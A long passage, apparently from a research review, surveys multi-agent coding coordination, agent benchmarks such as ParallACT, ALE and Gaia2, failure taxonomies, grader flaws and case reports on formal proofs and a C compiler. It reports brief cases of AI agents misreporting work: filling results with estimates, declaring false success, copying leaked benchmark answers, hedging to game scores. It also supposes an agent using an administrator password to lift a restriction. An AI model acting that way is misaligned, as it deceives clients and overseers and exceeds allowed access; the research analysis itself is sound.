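CooperBench mixes text conflicts with conflicts of meaning. STALE, a benchmark by Xia and colleagues, tests only conflicts of meaning. It uses 12 small functions from Django, a popular framework for building websites. Scripts change each function by renaming it, requiring an extra input, or changing the form of its result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 works from the old version to write new code that calls the function. In one task, the script renames a function that turns the letters in a phone number into digits. GPT-5.5 writes a new function that strips out spaces and hyphens and then calls the original function by its old name. Its code passes every test until the merge, then fails because no function by that name exists any more.

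This happened in 105 of 108 runs (97 percent). The rate is high because the task requires the agent to call the function, and the script breaks nearly any call written for the old version. The result confirms that a clean merge can hide a fault, but it is weak evidence of how well GPT-5.5 coordinates.

Sending the agent a short, accurate message about the finished change rescued 89 of the 108 runs (82 percent). The published rates imply that about 12 of the other 19 ended in a text conflict. In some runs, the agent had edited the changed function, although its task was only to use it.

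A message has to be specific to help. In *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (Muku, 2026), one agent renamed an invoice field and changed it from dollars to whole cents while another wrote code to add up invoices. With Claude Opus 4.8, the combined code failed in all 15 runs without coordination, and in all 15 runs where the second agent got only a vague warning that a teammate might be editing something. All 15 runs succeeded when the second agent learned the exact change before it started and the first agent's work was merged first. Muku built the tool that provides these instructions, and the successful version differed from the vague warning in timing and merge order as well as detail. Still, detail matters here because the second agent can't adjust for a switch from dollars to cents if the warning doesn't mention it.

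Agents working in parallel will often have less to tell each other than these messages contained. The messages in both experiments described a change that was already decided, whereas an agent halfway through a job may still be deciding what to call the field.

### Why reviewed code showed almost no conflicts

Xia and colleagues also looked for conflicts of meaning in real development. They found 417 pairs of related changes by Django's developers and had agents reimplement both changes from a common starting point without seeing each other's work. Only one of the 834 runs showed a conflict, and it broke a single test.

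Their early results had looked much worse because of a mistake in the grading. The aim was to count tests that fail only when both changes are present:

$$\Delta = \big|\,F_{AB} \setminus (F_A \cup F_B)\,\big|$$

Here F<sub>A</sub> is the set of tests that fail with change A alone, F<sub>B</sub> is the set that fail with change B alone, and F<sub>AB</sub> is the set that fail with both. At first, Xia and colleagues ran only A's tests on change A and only B's tests on change B, but both sets on the merged code. Suppose B breaks one of A's tests all by itself:

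| Code under test | Early grading | Corrected grading |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | A's tests pass | Both sets pass |
| B alone | B's tests pass | One of A's tests fails |
| A and B merged | One of A's tests fails | One of A's tests fails |
| Counts as a conflict between A and B? | Yes | No |

The early grading never ran A's tests on B alone, so it counted an ordinary bug in B as a conflict between A and B. Some agents had also edited the test files, so the graders could not apply the same tests to every version. Almost all the apparent conflicts disappeared once Xia and colleagues discarded those edits and ran both sets of tests on every version.

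The corrected rate of 1 in 834 probably understates the risk for new work. Django's developers had reviewed these changes and may have removed any conflicts before accepting them. Xia and colleagues also kept only pairs whose original versions merged cleanly. In one representative batch, about 36 percent of the candidate pairs failed because of text conflicts alone. Measuring how often agents produce conflicts of meaning in practice would require recording their parallel work before anyone reviews or repairs it.

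The evidence on how often agents' work overlaps is better. Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 2,807 code repositories and found that 40.2 percent had agent-written changes open at the same time. When Karthik replayed merges between changes by different agents, 41.7 percent had text conflicts. However, the same agent had written both changes in all but 0.5 percent of the overlapping pairs.

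### Requests from people who haven't spoken to each other

The agents in CooperBench know that they are partners, but in a large company, two people may each send an agent to change the same code without knowing about the other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 tasks of two kinds.

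In the 70 *complementary* tasks, the two pieces of code have to work together. One agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, a table of names and values. In the 85 *contradictory* tasks, both agents have to change the same code, and their changes clash. One person might want a function to return only selected fields while another wants more compact output, and both agents put their new setting in the same position in the function. Despite the name, the requests never rule each other out. In this example, two separate settings would satisfy both people.

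Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 50 contradictory and 35 complementary tasks. The costs below are in tokens, weighted roughly by price, and relative to one agent that has both requests:

| Arrangement | Contradictory: solved | Cost | Complementary: solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| One agent with both requests and the tests | 98% | 0.74 | 100% | 0.54 |
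| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, aware but unable to talk | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| Two at once, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| Two at once, each also given the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |
| Two at once, unaware, each with its own tests | 38% | 0.77 | – | – |

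The gap between one agent and two unaware agents was 46 points on contradictory tasks and 29 on complementary ones. Across six combinations of other models and harnesses, the gaps averaged 41 and 19 points, respectively.

When Claude Opus 4.8 agents could message each other, they completed only two more tasks of each kind than agents that were unaware of each other, a difference that could easily be chance. Messaging also raised the cost by about a quarter. Asking agents to announce every change and reconcile it before continuing did somewhat better, at 22 and 71 percent on the two kinds of task, and a version with private inboxes reached 32 and 77 percent. On the contradictory tasks, the private-inbox version used 2.23 times as many tokens as a single agent.

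Giving the tests to a single agent raised its score to 98 percent on contradictory tasks and 100 percent on complementary ones. So the tasks are solvable, and the single agent's earlier failures came mostly from code that differed from what the tests required, such as in a function's name or the form of its result. Two separate agents gained much less from having their own tests. Their score on contradictory tasks rose from 16 to 38 percent, so the gap between them and the single agent grew from 46 to 60 points. Each could now check its own part thoroughly, but not whether the parts fitted together.

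Many of the failures on contradictory tasks would have been easy to notice. In 58 percent of them, each agent's code worked alone but no merge of the two did, and Git reported a text conflict in nearly all of those cases. Mediratta and colleagues tried to repair such conflicts with the small model from CooperBench, which sees only a few lines around each one. A developer could instead give a strong model the conflict and both requests, which would probably recover many of the tasks. Failures on complementary tasks are harder to notice. In the most common kind, at 53 percent, the two parts merged cleanly but had mismatched names, inputs or data formats.

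### Why the messages did so little

In CooperBench, messages appear in the partner's prompt automatically. In ParallACT, agents have to check for messages, and they mostly did so at the beginning and end of their work. About a third of the messages went unread, and agents read only 21 to 23 percent before their first edit. An agent that read a message late could only use it to redo work.

In 59 percent of conversations about contradictory tasks and 74 percent about complementary ones, the agents reached a concrete agreement on names, inputs or who would edit what. Many of those runs still failed, sometimes because each agent left the merging to the other or both avoided the disputed code.

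Giving each agent the other's request made a much larger difference. The agents then chose an owner for the disputed code in 85 percent of contradictory conversations, and the share of runs with conflicting edits fell from 67 to 18 percent. In 15 percent of conversations, one agent did all the work while the other withdrew. This is a sensible solution, but it is mostly the same as using a single agent and costs more.

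Having the agents work one after the other recovered most of the loss at about the same cost as having them work at once, because the second agent could read the first agent's finished code. When agents could also see who had made earlier edits, the share of handovers in which an agent overwrote earlier work rose from 15 to 30 percent. The trajectories suggest that an agent with this history often mistook its predecessor's edits for failed attempts at its own task and replaced them. Without the history, it was more likely to treat the same code as part of the program and build on it. A company with hundreds of developers can't have all its agents take turns, but it could have them take turns on the few changes that touch the same code.

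### Larger groups

Agents do some jobs much better as a group than separately. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview. Each had its own computer, and they shared a forum where they could plan and review each other's findings. The group found 266 flaws. Separate agents running on the same model, each assigned its own part of the code, found 21.

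The comparison is uneven because the group used 27 million tokens and the separate agents used 6.5 million. The group used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the separate agents about 310,000. The group could also search anywhere, while the separate agents had to stay within each project's core directories. About half of the group's finds lay outside those directories. If only the other half count, the group used about 200,000 tokens per flaw, including the tokens it spent searching elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this measure.

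Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, and the separate agents found nine that the group missed. The group's agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which may have helped. A fairer test would give separate agents as many tokens as the group and the same freedom to choose where to look.

Anthropic's researchers also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game, a project whose parts depend on one another. They tried three sets of instructions: form teams, take prescribed roles, or obey one agent as chief executive. Which instructions the agents got made little difference. Every game was bad, with baffling interfaces and a speed that didn't suit human players.

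The models differed greatly in how they shared the work. In groups of 80, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but merged only a small fraction, because the changes often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 merged most of their changes while also working on each other's files. A high merge rate can therefore mean that agents coordinate well or that they rarely work on the same files.

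### Which tasks lose most from sharing

The coordination gap seems to depend most on how much each part relies on the others. When agents search for security flaws, one agent's miss doesn't undo what another finds, but when they write code together, an agent that renames a field can break everyone's code. In a scripted simulation by Muku, unrelated tasks merged correctly even without coordination. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) similarly reports that larger teams did better on short programming exercises, but that on tasks with sustained interaction, errors spread between agents and each agent had to compress what it knew into messages.

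Some jobs are also hard to divide among agents in advance. In customer service, for example, the customer reveals the necessary facts one message at a time. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) found that a single agent was the better choice for this work at every level of model ability it measured, and much cheaper.

Coordination gaps also appear when no single agent has all the facts. Anthropic's researchers gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, and the decisive evidence was in facts that only one agent had. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17 to 36 percent. The task involved no code merging, so Git can't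 be the only cause of coordination gaps.

Agents with unrelated tasks still depend on each other if they share state, meaning anything that several agents can change or use up. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with repeated requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Copies of one model may be especially prone to such problems because they tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game project, 18 of 30 agents created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name.

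Adding agents may hurt the performance of stronger models less. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents carry out physical tasks together in simulation, average success fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four. The strongest models' success rates stayed fairly stable, while one weak model's rate fell from 16.9 to 7.7 percent.

Conflicting requests produced the largest gaps in ParallACT, even though a joint solution always existed. When Anthropic's researchers gave agents goals that couldn't all be met, the agents often obstructed one another, though some recognised the conflict and agreed to stop.

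In the price job, two agents could each safely copy half of the rows, as long as neither changes the tables. If one of them also has to rename a column, it should finish renaming before the other writes any code that reads that column, or a single agent should do both. If one manager wants prices stored in dollars and another wants them in cents, the agents need to hear about both requests before either agent starts.

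## Benchmarks of whole jobs and analyses of why agents fail

The tests described so far are designed to isolate one ability at a time, but a real job such as the price migration can need all five. A benchmark of whole jobs measures how often an agent manages them together. It also catches failures that a single-ability test would miss, such as a correct spreadsheet in a format the client can't open.

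However, a single score doesn't show which ability failed. If the five abilities succeed or fail independently, the pass rate is the product of their five probabilities of success. An agent with a 90 percent chance of getting each one right would pass 59 percent of jobs (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). So would an agent that is perfect at four and judges completion correctly 59 percent of the time. A harness that made completion judgement perfect would raise the first agent's pass rate to only 66 percent and the second's to 100 percent, but a developer who sees only the pass rate can't tell which agent they have.

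### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the same brief and input files, and three people compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as the commissioned job. Mazeika and colleagues chose this overall judgement because work could satisfy every item on a checklist and still fall short of professional standards.

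In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, lists 41.3 percent for that model, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 20.8 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 17.9 percent for Claude Fable 5.1.

The score more than doubled between two versions of Fable, but the underlying improvement may have been smaller, because a project passes only if every part of it is acceptable. If each project had ten independent parts, raising the chance of getting each part right from 84 to 91.5 percent would raise the pass rate from 17 to 41 percent.

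Mazeika and colleagues also sorted the faults that evaluators found in the 2025 agents' work, using about 400 evaluations. A piece of work could have several faults:

| Fault | Share of work affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
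| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

An agent could have caught an empty file or a very short video by opening it, so those faults suggest that the agents were poor at judging whether their work was complete. More checking would not have helped an agent that couldn't draw any better. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to verify and fix their own work, especially in architecture and games, where checking means looking at the result or playing it. However, these agents failed almost every project, so the mix of faults may be quite different for a model that completes 41 percent.

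The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement would be high even by chance because they rejected nearly all the work. Two people who each accepted a random 3 percent of the work would agree about 94 percent of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). Agreement will be more informative now that agents produce a substantial amount of acceptable work, but Mazeika and colleagues expect it to fall as the work gets more complex.

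The index also leaves out projects that involve working in a team or talking with the client, and its briefs contain enough information to do the work. It therefore tests planning and judging when work is complete much more than coordination or knowing when to ask questions.

### Professional tasks with automatic graders

*Agents' Last Exam* (ALE; Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of work and mostly does without human evaluators. The Berkeley team collected 1,490 tasks in 55 fields with the help of more than 250 professionals. The agent works for up to five hours on a virtual machine with the software that people in the field use. Programs grade about 93 percent of the published task types, and a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about the rest.

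Most graders first apply a gate, a condition that the work must meet to get any credit at all. In one manufacturing task, the agent plans the path of a cutting tool. If the tool would collide with something, the score is zero. Otherwise, the grader compares the finished shape with a reference:

$$\text{score} = 0.70\,f_{0.3} + 0.30\,f_{2.0}$$

Here f₀.₃ is the share of the surface within 0.3 millimetres of the reference, and f₂.₀ is the share within 2 millimetres. If those shares are 60 and 95 percent, the score is 0.705.

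Gates can reduce a score to zero when part of the work is missing. In one task, Claude Opus 4.7 had to turn an orchestral recording into a printed score, a MIDI file and a screenshot. It exported only the MIDI file, so it got zero and the grader never looked at the notes. In an animation task, it had to reproduce about 13.6 seconds of movement but submitted about 4 seconds, and scored 0.43. In a simulation of plastic flowing into a mould, it filled in some of the results with estimates instead of values from the finished simulation, and a client who received the results file would have no reason to suspect this.

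Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, publishes the latest scores on its leaderboard *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses 122 public tasks.

| Model and harness | Pass rate | Average score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, ALE-Claw | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro, Kimi Code | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 42.6% | 73.1% |
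| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 30.3% | 48.4% |

Only four tasks separate the first model from the fourth. Together, the two columns show that Gemini 4 Carbon averaged about 58 percent of the marks on the tasks it failed, compared with about 26 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the newer model's failures are often partial successes, though the averages don't show whether it left something out or did everything slightly wrong.

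The columns for average scores and pass rates are easy to confuse. According to LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmark results, Google's model card gives 75.8 percent on ALE for one of its models, which is an average score, not a pass rate. Results also depend on the benchmark's version. On Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard for *Agents' Last Exam*, which has 147 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2 percent and GPT-6 Astra 34.2 percent. Both models gained 5 to 8 points in version 1.1 with the same harnesses, presumably because the tasks had changed. GPT-5.5 led the original paper's results with 24.0 percent, and some of the progress since then may therefore come from changes in the benchmark as well as better models.

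### Separate scores in one simulated phone

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on whole jobs but reports several scores. Meta first published the benchmark in *ARE* in September 2025. The agent works on a simulated phone with 12 apps and 101 tools, where messages arrive and time passes whether or not it acts. People wrote 800 scenarios in five groups. Another 320 scenarios repeat 160 of these under two harder conditions, one with random errors and distractions and one where other agents control some of the apps.

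| Part | What the agent has to do | GPT-5, high effort | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Make many changes in the right order | 69.2% | 57.9% |
| Search | Combine facts from several apps | 79.6% | 59.8% |
| Ambiguity | Ask when a request is unclear or impossible | 51.9% | 24.2% |
| Adaptability | Respond to events, such as a friend proposing another time | 40.4% | 38.1% |
| Time | Meet deadlines, such as ordering a cab if nobody replies within three minutes | 0.0% | 8.1% |
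| Noise | Cope with tool errors and irrelevant events | 35.4% | 27.7% |
| Agent2Agent | Get things done through agents that control the apps | 17.9% | 27.9% |
| Average | | 42.1% | 34.8% |

These first results are now out of date, since both models are from 2025, but they show that the model with the better average can be worse at a particular kind of work. GPT-5 led by 7 points overall but trailed by 10 when it had to work through other agents.

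The grader compares every action that changes something on the phone with a reference set. It checks that no reference action is missing, that each happens in time and that each comes after any actions it depends on. Agents can look things up as often as they like. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the grader matched the human verdict 98 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for an LLM judge on its own.

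GPT-5 scored zero for timing because the simulated clock keeps running while a model thinks, and GPT-5 at high effort thinks for a long time. When Froger and colleagues stopped counting that time, its score rose to 34.4 percent, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. The delay would still be a failure for a user waiting for a cab, but a developer would know to try a faster model or a lower effort setting before trying to teach the model about deadlines.

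The abilities overlap even though they have separate scores. A timing task usually involves searching too, so an agent that can't find the colleagues' names will fail it however well it tracks time.

### Labelling failed runs

ALE grades results. One of its makers said it also "partially" captures how agents fail, in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026). To learn more about why agents fail, researchers read the trajectories of failed runs and label what went wrong.

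The best-known set of labels for groups of agents is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, by Cemri and colleagues (2025). As *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes, experts studied five open-source systems on 150 tasks and identified 14 kinds of failure. A later dataset has more than 1,600 labelled runs from seven systems, according to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026). The kinds of failure fall into three categories, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares that Cemri and colleagues found in more than 200 runs:

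| Category | Kinds of failure include | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Disobeying the task's instructions, repeating steps | 41.77% |
| Misalignment between agents | Withholding information, ignoring another agent, not asking for clarification | 36.94% |
| Verification and termination | Stopping early, checking too little, approving wrong work | 21.30% |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) divides the last category further, using figures it presents as coming from its own agents. Premature termination accounts for 6.2 percent, missing or incomplete verification for 8.2 percent and incorrect verification for 9.1 percent. Together, the two kinds of poor checking are almost three times as common as stopping early, though an agent that checks poorly often stops early as a result.

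The name of the second category is misleading, because most of the failures in it don't require a second agent. Not asking for clarification, drifting away from the task, and acting against one's own reasoning account for 27.4 of the category's 32.3 points in the same set of figures, and a single agent could do all three. Using a single agent would therefore not necessarily avoid the category's failures, which are about a third of the total.

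Cemri and colleagues tested whether different people would assign the same labels. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a measure that corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here pₒ is how often the annotators agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If chance gave 50 percent agreement, a kappa of 0.88 would mean the annotators agreed 94 percent of the time. The evaluators in the Remote Labor Index had almost the same raw agreement, but if each of them accepted about 3 percent of the work, their kappa would be close to zero.

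### Why a label doesn't prove a cause

A high kappa means that people recognise the same mistake, not that the run would have succeeded without it.

A failed run often contains several mistakes. Suppose the agent in the price job assumes the wrong text encoding, which makes 20,000 rows fail to copy. It then counts only the rows that arrived, finds no problem and reports success. One reader might label the failure a wrong assumption and another incorrect verification. A proper count would have revealed the missing rows, but the migration would have succeeded only if the agent could also fix the encoding. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels per run.

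ALE's own analysis shows how easily labels can support the wrong conclusion. Sun and colleagues had one language model summarise each failed run of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and another assign a single cause:

| Group | Causes and their shares |
|---|---|
| Approach, 47% | Wrong strategy 30%, incomplete or abandoned 17% |
| Understanding, 31% | Gap in specialist knowledge 25%, made-up data 6% |
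| Execution, 22% | Wrong format 10%, bugs 8%, trouble with graphical software 4% |

They conclude that specialist knowledge is the main bottleneck, because the first two groups cover about three quarters of the failures. But only 25 percent of the failures are labeled as a lack of specialist knowledge, even though the model was told to use that label whenever an expert would have avoided the mistake. The definition of a wrong strategy excludes mistakes that come from not knowing the field. By these labels, choosing a plan and carrying it out was a bigger problem than knowledge.

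The "incomplete" label also does not show whether the agent thought it had finished. For failures on Terminal-Bench 3, Turing, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, labelled this separately from the cause of the failure. The most common cause, at 38.4 percent, was misreading the problem. In 65.4 percent of all failures, the agent had run its own checks, taken them as passed and declared success. These findings are consistent, because an agent that misreads a task will probably write checks for the task it thinks it has.

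Another problem is that researchers often label only the failed runs. If 60 percent of failed runs skipped the final check, but so did 55 percent of successful runs, skipping it is not a convincing explanation for failure. Kirgis (2025) compares both kinds of run, using an automated reading of 2,184 trajectories from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many agents on nine benchmarks. Agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could verify a candidate solution. Part of this difference may be because easier tasks are also easier to check.

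The most convincing way to find out why an agent fails is to change one thing and run the task again. Froger and colleagues did this by stopping the clock, and Singh and colleagues by telling agents what had changed in their environment. Froger and colleagues also swapped the models in a team of agents. When the lead agent and its helpers all ran on Llama 4 Maverick, a weaker model, the team succeeded in 8.5 percent of scenarios. Using Claude 4 Sonnet for either the lead or the helpers roughly doubled that rate, and using it for both raised it to 29.3 percent. The weaker model had therefore limited the team in both roles, which a single label per failed run could not have shown.

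Such comparisons can still mislead if they leave out cases that don't fit. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model matters about three times as much as the harness. Changing the model moved ALE's pass rate by up to 16.8 points, while changing the harness moved it by 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 for Claude Opus 4.7. But this comparison omits GPT-5.4. In their main results, GPT-5.4 passed 20.5 percent of tasks in the OpenClaw harness and 7.2 percent in Codex, a 13-point difference that is nearly as big as the largest difference between models.

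### When the grader is wrong

Benchmarks sometimes wrongly fail or pass an agent. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, gives an example from tau-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service test that Advani studied. A customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the ticket and refuses, which leaves the airline's database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Kang says the do-nothing agent outperforms one of OpenAI's reasoning models on such tasks.

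Agents can also get the right answer in the wrong way. Kirgis describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 came across the benchmark's data in a web search and took the answer from it. Mercor (2026), the company that made the APEX-Agents benchmark of banking, consulting and legal tasks, found that models raised their scores by hedging heavily instead of committing to an answer.

A grader that checks only the result may also miss harm the agent does along the way. *ShellBench* (2026) compares seven benchmarks of professional work, and only one of them, AutomationBench, tests safety. It has 600 business workflows with company rules and misleading records planted in the data. In the price job, an agent that used an administrator's password to lift the read-only restriction would pass any test that only compared the two databases.

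Faulty tasks, by contrast, make agents look worse than they are. Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of its 89 tasks, and most of the agents it retested improved, with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gaining 12.1 percent. According to Kang, correcting the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of coding tasks, also changes about 24 percent of the model rankings.

Benchmark authors now revise their tests over time. Mercor changed its tasks and grading so that noncommittal answers no longer earn credit. METR (2026), which measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, removed 15 of its 170 tasks, updated 53 and added 73. ALE keeps most of its tasks private and plans to replace some of the public ones about every six months, so that developers can't tune their models to the benchmark.

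Kang's group has also published a checklist that benchmark authors can use to assess whether a pass means the agent completed the task. An easy first step is to run an agent that does nothing and publish its score next to the others.

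## Case reports and records of agents in use

Benchmark tasks seldom take agents more than a few hours, and they are designed so that a grader can check the result. Evidence about longer and messier work comes from reports on single projects and records of everyday use. A report on one project can seldom prove why the agents succeeded or failed, because hardly anyone repeats a two-week project with one thing changed.

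### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, the equation *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. In 1995, Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long. Mathematicians have since worked on formalising it, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days that August.

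Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform that solved this problem, says the agents also duplicated one another's work.

That platform, Prove2Me, keeps every statement in a shared graph and links each one to the smaller statements that agents have split it into. Fermat's Last Theorem was at the top, above three hard results by Mazur, Wiles and Ribet that together rule out any solution to Fermat's equation. Agents kept splitting these results until the pieces were small enough to prove.

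The graph was therefore the plan, and any agent could extend it by splitting a statement. An agent could query the graph for unproved pieces that were ready to work on, so it didn't have to remember what the other agents had already established. Prove2Me also stored each statement and its proof in separate files, which let many agents work at once without editing the same file. Each statement had a plain-language description, so agents could search for existing results and avoid proving them again.

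A false statement could waste all the effort spent trying to prove it. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and they caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's argument. The second agent checked the point, agreed and dropped its planned approach.

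The agents were much worse at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. They had estimated that Ribet's theorem would take months, but they proved the part they needed within about a week. An agent that dropped every piece with a long estimate would have given up on a proof it could finish.

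People occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The earlier runs failed and the run on Prove2Me succeeded, which is fairly good evidence that the graph helped. But the successful run could also build on the earlier ones, which supplied about 7 percent of the proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.

### The same theorem with 1,000 agents

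*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a second project, in which a team of 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 produced a formal proof in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. The agents shared code through Git and used an ordinary SQL database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work. One lead agent was instructed to split up the problem and assign the parts. The other 999, the helpers, were told to expect work from the lead and to check with it if a task was unclear.

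| | First project | Second project |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early version of Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents generated | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |
| Statements supplied | The theorem itself | The theorem and 59 milestones |
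| Proofs supplied | Existing Lean libraries | An existing Lean library and 47 lemmas from the first project |
| Shared record | Prove2Me's graph | SQL database |
| Direction | Occasional priorities from a researcher | 19 automatic reminders to the lead |

The comparison doesn't establish that Fable 5.2 can do without a platform like Prove2Me. The 59 milestones partly replaced the graph by setting out for the team which large pieces the proof should have, and agents had already proved the 47 lemmas with Prove2Me's help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models formalised the proof in 30 hours, but they started from a prepared outline with some of the pieces proved.

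The speed is also hard to interpret because the second team, which finished in about a ninth of the time, was far larger. If "dozens" means 50, the first project took about 13,000 agent-hours and the second about 29,000. The reminders, which gave the lead the time remaining and encouraged it to keep going, may also have helped if the model tended to stop early.

DAPLab cites the first project as evidence that agents' environments matter as much as their models. The failed attempts do suggest that the environment matters a lot, but neither project ran two models in the same environment, so its effect can't be compared with the model's. Isolating the effect of the graph would require running one model several times on the same statements and lemmas, with and without Prove2Me.

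### What Lean can and can't decide

In both projects, a program outside the team checked each proof and rejected any that were wrong. The agents therefore couldn't finish by falsely reporting success, as happened in about 6 percent of the customer-service runs.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a given statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement is the one somebody wanted to prove. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the risk of a mismatch is small because the theorem fits on one line. In the first project, a separate program confirmed that the agents' statement of the theorem matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Lean also doesn't check how well a proof is written, and Anthropic says most of this one isn't yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

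The gap is wider when the goal is a whole book. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 formalised a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages in Lean. The project took a week, about $100,000 and 30,000 agents, most of which worked briefly on a single small piece. Lean would accept a correct proof about a wrongly defined object, so one reviewing agent compared every change with the book while another checked the quality of the code. At one point the agents had to replace a placeholder definition with the real one and repair the proofs that relied on it.

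Agents also proved things the book didn't need, which Gloeckle and colleagues call "rabbit hole" content. A cleanup began only after the researchers changed the agents' prompts. Because a line count would have included the unneeded proofs as progress, the researchers instead tracked 340 chosen theorems and definitions. The agents completed all of them.

Coordination also created extra work. Changes waited in a single queue to join the shared code, and by the time one reached the front, it might no longer fit what others had added. The agent then had to fix it and queue again.

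Most work has no checker like Lean. In the price job, a script can confirm that all 50,000 rows match, but no program can confirm that the manager would be happy with how the migration went.

### A compiler that passed its tests

Software projects usually rely on tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to include. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites.

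Agents chose their own tasks, with no lead agent or dependency graph. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file named after it, and if two agents claimed the same one, Git made the second choose again. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one.

Running agents in parallel stopped helping when they reached the Linux kernel, which is effectively one large test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and then overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one. Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that the agents could treat as correct. The harness compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the selected files. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC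 to narrow down which ones caused the failure. Each agent could then work on a different bug in different files.

The finished compiler still had serious defects:

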